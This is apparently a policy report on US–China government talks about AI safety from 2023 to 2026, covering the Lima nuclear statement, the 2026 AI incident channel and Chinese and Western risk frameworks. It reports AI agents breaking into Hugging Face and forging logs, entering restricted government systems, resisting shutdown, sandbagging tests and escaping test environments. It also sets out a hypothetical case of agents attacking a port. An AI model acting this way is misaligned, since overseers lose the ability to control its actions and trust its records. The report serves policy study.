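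American and Chinese talks on nuclear arms control stalled at about the same time. Officials had met in November 2023, and the Americans proposed advance notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline and steps to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that China gave no substantive answer and declined a second meeting. China's reluctance in Geneva may therefore not have been specific to AI.

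### European governments

China found it easier to agree with France. On 6 May 2024, eight days before the Geneva meeting, the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance during Xi's state visit to Paris. They promised to promote safe and trustworthy AI and to build on the work of the United Nations, and invited each other to their upcoming AI conferences in Shanghai and Paris. The declaration avoided the dispute over chips, and its support for the UN suited Beijing, but it set no limits on frontier models and created no regular talks between regulators. Its clearest result was that China accepted the invitation and sent a vice premier to the Paris summit.

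The European Union had raised AI with China before the Woodside summit. At a high-level digital dialogue in Beijing on 18 September 2023, the two sides discussed AI along with rules for online platforms and data. The concrete outcome was an action plan on the safety of products sold online, which is unrelated to advanced AI.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. This time they agreed on nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is almost identical on this point.

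The two texts differ more elsewhere. The American one adds that the leaders saw a need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The Chinese one contains neither statement and refers instead to international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The nuclear sentence in each text doesn't mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. Only a news report, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), says that humans should have control "instead of AI".

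Sullivan wrote that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. The United States had already made such a promise on its own in 2022, and it made a similar one with Britain and France. In February 2023 it included the promise in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other countries to join, but removed it that November because some governments objected. Lawfare suggests that the earlier American promise may have made a joint one less attractive to Beijing, since Washington would be giving up nothing new. People also tend to value a proposal less when it comes from a rival. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and Sullivan thought China was reluctant to be seen taking a different position.

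Nobody outside the Chinese government has explained why it changed its position. In Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to support a text from Seoul on AI and nuclear weapons. Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Differences in wording may be part of the reason. The Seoul text, from a conference on military AI that September, called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision.

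The Lima sentence leaves out most of the places where a military would be likely to use AI. Suppose one AI system studies satellite and radar data and wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a second ranks the possible responses. The president has a few minutes, sees only what the two systems present, and orders a launch. The government has kept its word because a human made the decision. The broader American promise would at least require people to be involved in assessing the warning, because the warning informs the decision. The Lima sentence also does not define "control" or provide a way for either country to check the other's systems.

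Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a long-term risk in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere". He later called the statement "a breaking of the seal".

Brookings gives a more restrained assessment, noting that the leaders made parallel declarations rather than a formal agreement, and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. They had negotiated when and how to announce a policy that each already preferred. Brookings considers this a reasonable model for later understandings, because neither side has to trust the other to keep a bargain. But because each government already preferred the policy, the statement probably changed little about how either military operates. It showed that the two governments could agree on a sentence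 about AI, but its value as a first step depended on further action. By May 2026, according to News Times, neither government had added any detail.

### Eighteen months without official talks

When reporters in Lima asked whether Trump would carry the agreement forward, Sullivan said he had no assurances. He urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but told the Los Angeles Times that the team had a "far more laissez-faire" approach and did not seem very interested. The two governments held no official talks on AI safety from then until May 2026, when alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped bring the subject back. Their negotiations over AI in this period were mostly about chip exports and access to computing power, according to Geopolitechs.

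Competition gave both governments reasons to avoid talks. Singer told the New York Times that American officials had been comfortable including China in safety discussions partly because they were confident of their lead. In early 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model powerful enough to shake that confidence. The Trump administration cited winning the race against China as a reason to loosen AI rules. Chinese sceptics took the looser rules as proof that American talk of safety was a trap. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports the exchanges, said in the same New York Times report that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, believed the Americans were "talking about one thing but doing the other".

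According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States has long proposed guardrails when its lead is small and relied on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. In Singer's account of 2024 and 2025, Washington was instead more willing to talk when it felt safely ahead, which fits the timing of the pause better. The return to talks in 2026 partly fits the Chinese view, since by then many Americans thought China was only months behind. But Mythos had also made the danger much more concrete, so the size of the lead cannot be the whole explanation.

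Even unofficial contact could be politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited Chinese and American researchers to a public forum in Washington in 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Sanders should not be "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate ...". Within weeks, Bessent was helping to arrange official talks with China on the same subject.

Chinese analysts also doubted whether an American promise would last. A later Congress or president could abandon an agreement, or use whatever China had disclosed under it as evidence that China was not complying. Some worried that a two-country arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries at the UN, according to Geopolitechs. In January 2026, with official talks still suspended, Sullivan argued that Track 2 meetings were valuable and should continue, but could not replace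 direct contact between governments.

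## The US–China government talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made AI a subject of official talks again in Beijing in mid-May 2026, four months after Sullivan's appeal for direct contact. Their economic negotiators then set up a dialogue on AI before the presidents met again in Washington in September. There the governments agreed on the incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The presidents met a third time in Shenzhen in November.

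### What brought the governments back

In the spring, the alarm was about hacking because Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks, the danger the scientists in London warned of that April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the planned talks as a way to keep such models from non-state actors. Washington also worried that a Chinese company would build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, according to The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*.

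On 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of China's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, published an essay that used the AI model Mythos to show how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to bring other countries into an effective system of rules.

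Over the summer a different danger became public, that of AI attacking without being told to. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and forged logs to cover their tracks. This happened during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI and security researchers disclosed the scale of the break-in shortly before the September talks. In the spring, another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual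 patients' records.

All of these agents ran on American models, so the United States now had to reassure China. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans had wondered whether China took runaway AI seriously. By September 2026, Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that the Chinese side had "expressed concern" about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. In the same weeks, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

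### From Beijing to New York

On 14 May, while the presidents were still meeting in Beijing, Bessent gave the first public account of the summit's AI discussion. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he announced the safety protocol and said that the United States could hold talks because "we are in the lead". Five days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

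Washington published no equivalent announcement, which Asia Society took as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. The American summary of the summit was titled *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. Only Beijing may have written down the promise to hold talks because such a promise fits more easily into a doctrine than into a list of deals.

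Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen to begin. One obstacle was distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build its K3 model. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China called the accusation groundless.

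On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent was due to ask a Chinese vice premier to cooperate on security, the NSA accused the vice premier's government of tolerating theft. The NSA is also one of the agencies that assess frontier models for the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the rivalry had threatened to derail the dialogue, but it is less clear that either government came close to cancelling. When Reuters first reported that the talks would take place in mid-September, a Treasury spokesperson replied that no meeting was planned, but the two sides met soon after the NSA's accusations.

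Beijing wanted the talks. Three people familiar with the preparations told Reuters that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed their importance and regarded them as a major result for the leaders' summit. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial dialogue on AI between the two countries, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals, including one to ask AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent cyberattacks. At a meeting of G20 officials in North Carolina shortly before the talks, China also signed an American-backed agreement that discourages governments from writing new rules specifically for AI.

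Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue was now in place, that another session might follow in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in an article that China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

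The Chinese Commerce Ministry later gave the meeting a more formal status. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the ministry says He and Bessent agreed to establish the dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism for trade consultations and had already held its first session. On that account, the first official US–China talks on AI since Geneva took place during a four-day trade negotiation that ended in Washington on 23 September. The only detail the ministry gave of the discussion was that the two men exchanged views on AI's risks and benefits.

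### Washington: one agreement under two names

Xi arrived in Washington the same day for a three-day state visit. The White House published its list of results on the evening of 25 September, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China followed on the 26th. The table compares the passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The last row draws on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

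| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it instead of AI | China "respects the US side's wording" |

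Apart from the names, the texts are nearly identical, which suggests that negotiators settled the wording together. Trump had decided that "artificial" made the technology sound fake and wanted every American document to use "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the change. The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said it attached importance to the American position, but kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own texts. Xinhua's first bulletin on the agreement, *Urgent* (2026), also used "artificial intelligence".

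Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. By that definition, the American text creates a channel for accidents with machines that do not yet exist. Bessent plainly means present-day models as well, so the negotiators are unlikely to misunderstand each other. The Chinese wording is still safer, because under the American text an official who was not at the talks might later have to decide whether a misbehaving coding agent counts as an "SI incident".

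Neither government promised to restrain its developers. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more guarded, saying at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

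Some Chinese commentators wanted more from the dialogue than the published text contains. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (2026), who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the louder the calls to slow down, the faster everyone goes, because no one will stop alone. Li suggests that the two countries set red lines for high-risk behaviour as well as warn each other of incidents. Li also reports that Xi proposed jointly preventing the misuse of AI during the talks.

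On 28 September a foreign reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its position. The reporter said Beijing had always favoured broad, multilateral rules, but the new arrangement looked more like Washington's narrow approach of safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, avoided the comparison and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* also quotes him calling the talks with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. The reporter had a point, because China accepted a two-country arrangement on a narrow subject that had started as an American proposal.

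### Shenzhen and the promise about military AI

On 10 November Bessent told the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York what he expected from the next round. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects.

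China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In May he had urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". This time he seems to have talked mostly about expanding cooperation and managing differences, judging by 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. The report attributes the detailed plans for AI to Bessent alone.

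Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Trump told the summit that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he added that "we have to watch it".

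The next day, back in Washington, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called it very important. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general, but not weapons or armed forces.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then speaks of "major military actions", and later of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. The broadest version would prohibit an AI system from choosing targets in an air campaign without human involvement, while the narrowest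 would allow it as long as a human had launched the campaign.

Xi may well have agreed to some such principle in conversation, but an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding could cite only a television interview with the American Treasury secretary. When Biden and Xi made their statement about nuclear weapons in 2024, both governments published almost the same sentence, which either could later quote to the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Commanders in both armed forces would face that pressure, so the exact wording matters.

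There is no good evidence that the two governments held the full session of the dialogue they had promised for November. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had still not announced a date. Neither the Global Times account of the meeting nor the reports of Bessent's interview mention a separate session, and it seems that none had been announced by early December. The presidents' exchange about AI may have taken the session's place, or officials may have met without publicity.

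Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of their tariff truce, which they extended by two months from 10 November. Neither government appears to have announced any plans for AI at the meeting.

### Why the Treasury is in charge

The Treasury is an unusual department to lead talks on AI safety. Bessent got the role mainly because Trump had given him the trade negotiations with China, which the AI dialogue grew out of, and because he had a long-standing interest in AI, according to Asia Society. Bessent also had a regular counterpart in He Lifeng, who oversees finance and China's trade talks with the United States. Before September, people briefed on the plans had thought that Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's technology policy and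 ranks above He Lifeng in the Communist Party, might lead the Chinese side. The choice of He Lifeng kept AI with the trade negotiators on both sides.

The arrangement has advantages over the Geneva talks. Bessent is close to Trump, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, so both can take a question to their president. They also have other reasons to keep meeting. But the officials who know how to test a model work in other bodies, which compete for influence over AI. The table is based on Asia Society's survey of the two bureaucracies.

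| Body | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | Bessent's access to Trump; leads the trade talks | Small staff, little history in AI policy |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department | The government's largest group of experts on testing frontier models | Companies cooperate voluntarily; it cannot block a release |
| US National Security Agency | Cyber expertise and great weight in Washington | An intelligence agency, so an awkward partner for China |
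| US Office of the National Cyber Director | Helped draft Trump's June order on frontier AI | Focused on defending networks |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024 | Concerned with nuclear and radiological risks |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | Centred on online content and data |
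| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international talks on AI | Lacks technical staff and authority over other ministries |
| Shanghai AI Lab and similar institutes | Can evaluate advanced models | No formal power to negotiate |

US policy on AI testing has been turbulent. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. That month Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release, so that agencies can measure its hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Secrecy makes sense for a benchmark of offensive skill, but it would make it hard for Bessent to offer China a common testing standard.

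In China, control over AI is split between ministries and between senior leaders. He Lifeng's influence reaches into the economic planning agency, but the internet regulator comes under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and the security services and the military have their own interests in AI. Asia Society thinks the officials who negotiate may not control the institutions that would have to carry out any agreement. It would treat Zeng Yi's presence in a future delegation as a sign of how serious Beijing is about discussing the technical risks.

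The dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade mechanism. If the tariff truce collapses in January, Bessent and He may have little time or political room to discuss AI. Friction over technology was already growing before the presidents met in Shenzhen. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

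### What the incident channel is

The US and China have agreed to create a line of communication for AI incidents. Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has said publicly whether the line is working yet, who will staff it, what counts as an incident, or what the receiving side must do, including whether it must reply.

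The threshold is the hardest of these to settle, and the proposals so far would cover different incidents. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security. Paul Triolo, the analyst who reported on the Shanghai conference, told VOA that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

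Triolo's test would have required a message about the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents entered a company's systems without permission. Chan's probably would not have, unless the damage turned out to be large. Under Bessent's, the answer would depend on whether officials thought that 700 agents forging logs threatened national security, and American and Chinese officials could reasonably disagree about that. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor events, and staff might stop taking them seriously. If the threshold were high, the line would go unused for months and nobody would know whether it still worked.

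Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government that has one will want the other side to know it meant no harm. A government that launches an attack will not report it. Criminal attacks fall between the two. If a gang in a third country used an American model against a Chinese bank, Washington would have good reason to tell Beijing but might not know about the attack.

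### A port stops working

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents on a Friday evening. Some of them escape from the sealed test network, take over rented servers and break into the computers of a port near Shanghai, stopping the cranes. The agents then alter the logs to hide what they have done.

Before anyone can send a warning about an AI incident, the company has to notice it and tell its government. The company may not notice for some time, since its own records may be false, and its lawyers may then prefer to investigate for a few days before reporting. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The June US order does not require this, because it covers only voluntary reviews before a model's release.

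Suppose the company calls Washington within the hour anyway. Several agencies will want to examine the evidence before the government admits to a rival that an American system has crippled a Chinese port. Some may not want to reveal how much of the port's network they can see. It is already Saturday in China, and hours may pass if the decision has to go up to the Treasury secretary.

The message then has to reach someone who can use it. The trade officials under He would not be able to see the attack, while police and military cyber specialists would be tracing it to servers in the United States. If the message stays in the wrong ministry until Monday, the people preparing a response will not have seen it.

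Chinese officials might not believe the apology anyway, because a government that had attacked the port on purpose would send the same one. The Thailand group had run into this problem in its exercise with the faulty weapon. Washington could make its account more credible by sending the server addresses and passwords the agents are using. Chinese engineers could check these against their own records and shut the agents out. But the details might also reveal American methods, and Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

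The port's engineers could also discover the intruders first. Chinese officials would then want to ask Washington whether the agents were American. Bessent has described a way for governments to report their own incidents, but not a way to ask about anyone else's. A line that governments could use for questions as well as warnings would still be useful when a developer did not know its agents had escaped. It would work much better if governments had to reply, even if only to say they were investigating.

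A scenario in Lawfare describes an advanced system in a third country that buys up assets and tries to get into critical infrastructure, leaving the United States and China perhaps minutes to act together. Sisson thinks an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents. A channel between trade negotiators would have to pass such a case to another channel almost immediately, and the governments would need to arrange that beforehand.

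### What earlier hotlines teach

Earlier US–China crises mainly showed that a hotline does little good if nobody answers. According to The Straits Times, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The call during the 2023 balloon incident also went unanswered. Both times, the technical connection mattered less than whether anyone in Beijing had permission to answer. A Chinese duty officer who receives a message about the port may need instructions from superiors before replying, even if a reply would calm the situation.

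Christopher LaRoche also looks back at the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, which EconoTimes summarises. In his view, the United States and China differ in having no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning and no common idea of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The two main proposals for making the channel work rely on regular use. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary line, limited to technical information about incidents, that staff keep in practice through routine exchanges between emergencies. Because it would impose no enforceable commitments, neither government would have to give up an advantage to join. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose standing meetings on AI risks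 and incidents. They draw on a 1998 agreement between the two countries to hold regular military talks on safety at sea. They find that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

That precedent also shows how much regular meetings depend on politics. China called off the maritime talks, among others, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, when the two navies had more reason than usual to talk. No design for an AI channel can prevent a government from doing the same, but regular use would at least reveal the problem early. If the staff on each side exchanged a test message every week and discussed one incident from the news every month, Washington would know within days that Beijing had stopped answering, instead of finding out while the cranes were stopped.

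## Which risks each side names and how it ranks them

On 14 September 2026, six days before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out what Chinese regulators consider dangerous about AI. The American position is more scattered because states such as California and AI companies fill the gaps in federal policy with their own rules, as OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* points out. Any comparison therefore sets one official Chinese list against several Western ones, some of which companies wrote for themselves.

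### Three versions of the Chinese framework

TC260 issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework separated risks in the technology, such as bias, tampering and opaque reasoning, from risks in its use. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists four areas of use: networks, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics.

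A year later TC260 revised the document because progress had gone "beyond expectation". It was referring to new reasoning models and the free release of small, efficient ones, according to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governing principle and added a class of "derivative" risks, meaning effects on society as a whole, such as falling demand for labour. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

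TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says much more than the earlier versions about what models do by themselves. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and asks whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control. The framework later describes models that take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Several of these behaviours resemble those in the Beijing scientists' red lines.

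The drafters give examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Some detected that they were being tested and did worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Others exploited a flaw to break out of the test environment and into real systems to get a better score. TC260 names no company, but the last description fits the Hugging Face break-in.

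These cases appear in the chapter on flaws in the model, under the same heading as hallucination, the tendency to state false things confidently. AI escaping human control also appears among the derivative risks, where a reader would expect to find a distant danger to society. The first placement seems more important because it makes deception of testers a defect that a Chinese developer should look for and repair, like any other.

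Version 3.0 also has separate sections on agents and robots. It says an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, get human approval for high-risk actions, and lose its credentials when it is retired. OhmyNews compares this to how a company manages staff from hiring to departure.

### Shorter lists in the West

Western lists of risks mostly concern what the most capable models can do. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), an example text for developers who follow the European Union's code of practice, has four main categories of risk: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute has also stressed national security and crime since it changed its name. Bills before the US Congress deal with audits of developers, kill switches and a ban on superintelligence.

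Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its strictest measures for threats that it identifies through "critical capability levels". In April 2026 the company merged two of its categories, misaligned models and AI that does AI research, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI also links these two risks. It opposes fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, because people may lose practical control once they cannot understand the research they supervise, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). On this subject, TC260 and the leading American developers now describe much the same danger.

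Other subjects get less attention in these lists. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote models with published weights while the risks remain "largely unaddressed". Concentration of power comes up mainly as a contest between countries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the democracies' lead to stay "as large as possible", according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. On military AI, the firmest joint statement is still the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, mentioned in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

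### A comparison of 44 documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues tried to measure how much the two countries' texts overlap. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, draft laws, corporate white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

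Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if the two sides partly agreed but differed in important ways, and "weak" if most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphasis.

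| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI for safety; bringing interested groups together |
| Moderate | Weak robustness, bias, opaque models, dangerous capabilities, poor cybersecurity | Outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, controls on inputs, liability, pilot schemes |

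Agreement was strongest on uncontroversial topics such as software reliability. The "moderate" rating for dangerous capabilities is an average of quite different results. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical and biological weapons and some on cyberattacks, but only limited Chinese interest in AI's power to persuade people. Self-replication and evasion of human control were discussed much more widely in American texts than in Chinese ones.

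Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese ones, so to some extent the study compares the Biden administration with Chinese technology firms. The ratings are also a matter of judgement, and the team did not calculate how often the two raters agreed before discussing them.

The source documents on both sides have since changed. Trump cancelled the Biden order that supplied much of the American material, and all three versions of TC260's framework came out after the team had collected its documents. In 2024 TC260 included AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a draft safety standard, then removed them from a later draft. The following year, version 2.0 of its framework described how terrorists might use AI to design and make such weapons. A repeat of the study would probably find much more overlap on loss of control,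 but most of the Western passages on it would now come from companies.

### The positions side by side

The Western column below mixes governments with companies, because on several risks only companies have taken a detailed position.

| Risk | China | West | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Unskilled people gain attack tools, defences fall behind, and agents may attack unprompted | One of four main categories for developers under the EU code | TC260; *Safety Security Framework* |
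| Biological misuse | Extremists or terrorists may learn to design and make weapons | Biden's order asked how much AI adds to other sources of help | People's Daily Online; Siddiqui and colleagues |
| Loss of control | AI must always stay under human control | OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement for now | TC260; InfoCom |
| Military use | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States made the same statement | Hürriyet Daily News |
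| Political content and social stability | Illegal content may threaten the state's ideological security | American texts have no equivalent; the EU-style list includes manipulation | OhmyNews; *Safety Security Framework* |
| Jobs | AI weakens the value of labour | Outside the four main categories | People's Daily Online; *Safety Security Framework* |
| Open-weight models | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy | Governments promote them and have done little about the risks | TC260; Özcan and colleagues |
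| Concentration of power | Some countries use technological monopoly and export controls to hold others back | Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead | TC260; The Brussels Times |

### How high loss of control ranks

None of these lists is in order of importance. TC260's five-level grading depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. The same model could therefore be graded low in a video game and high in a power station.

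Other documents show priorities more clearly. In late 2025 Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarised a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. The government's arms control white paper, covered in the same issue, mentioned only one weapons risk from AI, its combination with dual-use chemicals.

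Testing shows a similar pattern. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has a safety benchmark that covers topics such as "appeal for power", but its update for early 2025 gave results only for hallucination, according to ChinAI. All fifteen models in those results hallucinated more than 10 per cent of the time. Hallucination is already a problem for customers, which gives a state institute good reason to measure it first.

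Loss of control has since moved up in China's ranking of AI risks. In July 2026 Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* treats this wording as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. TC260 built its September framework around similar categories. The day after it came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of inherent and secondary risks and called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). That month Concordia AI also reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that at an earlier stage, before Mythos, Chinese leaders had raised the subject but "haven't made up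 their mind".

Chinese scientists, officials and companies rank the risks differently. Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council of a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Geopolitechs describes unofficial dialogues in which Chinese officials and industry people were mostly concerned with other issues, such as American chip restrictions, the filing of models, copyright in training data and rules for chatbots that imitate people.

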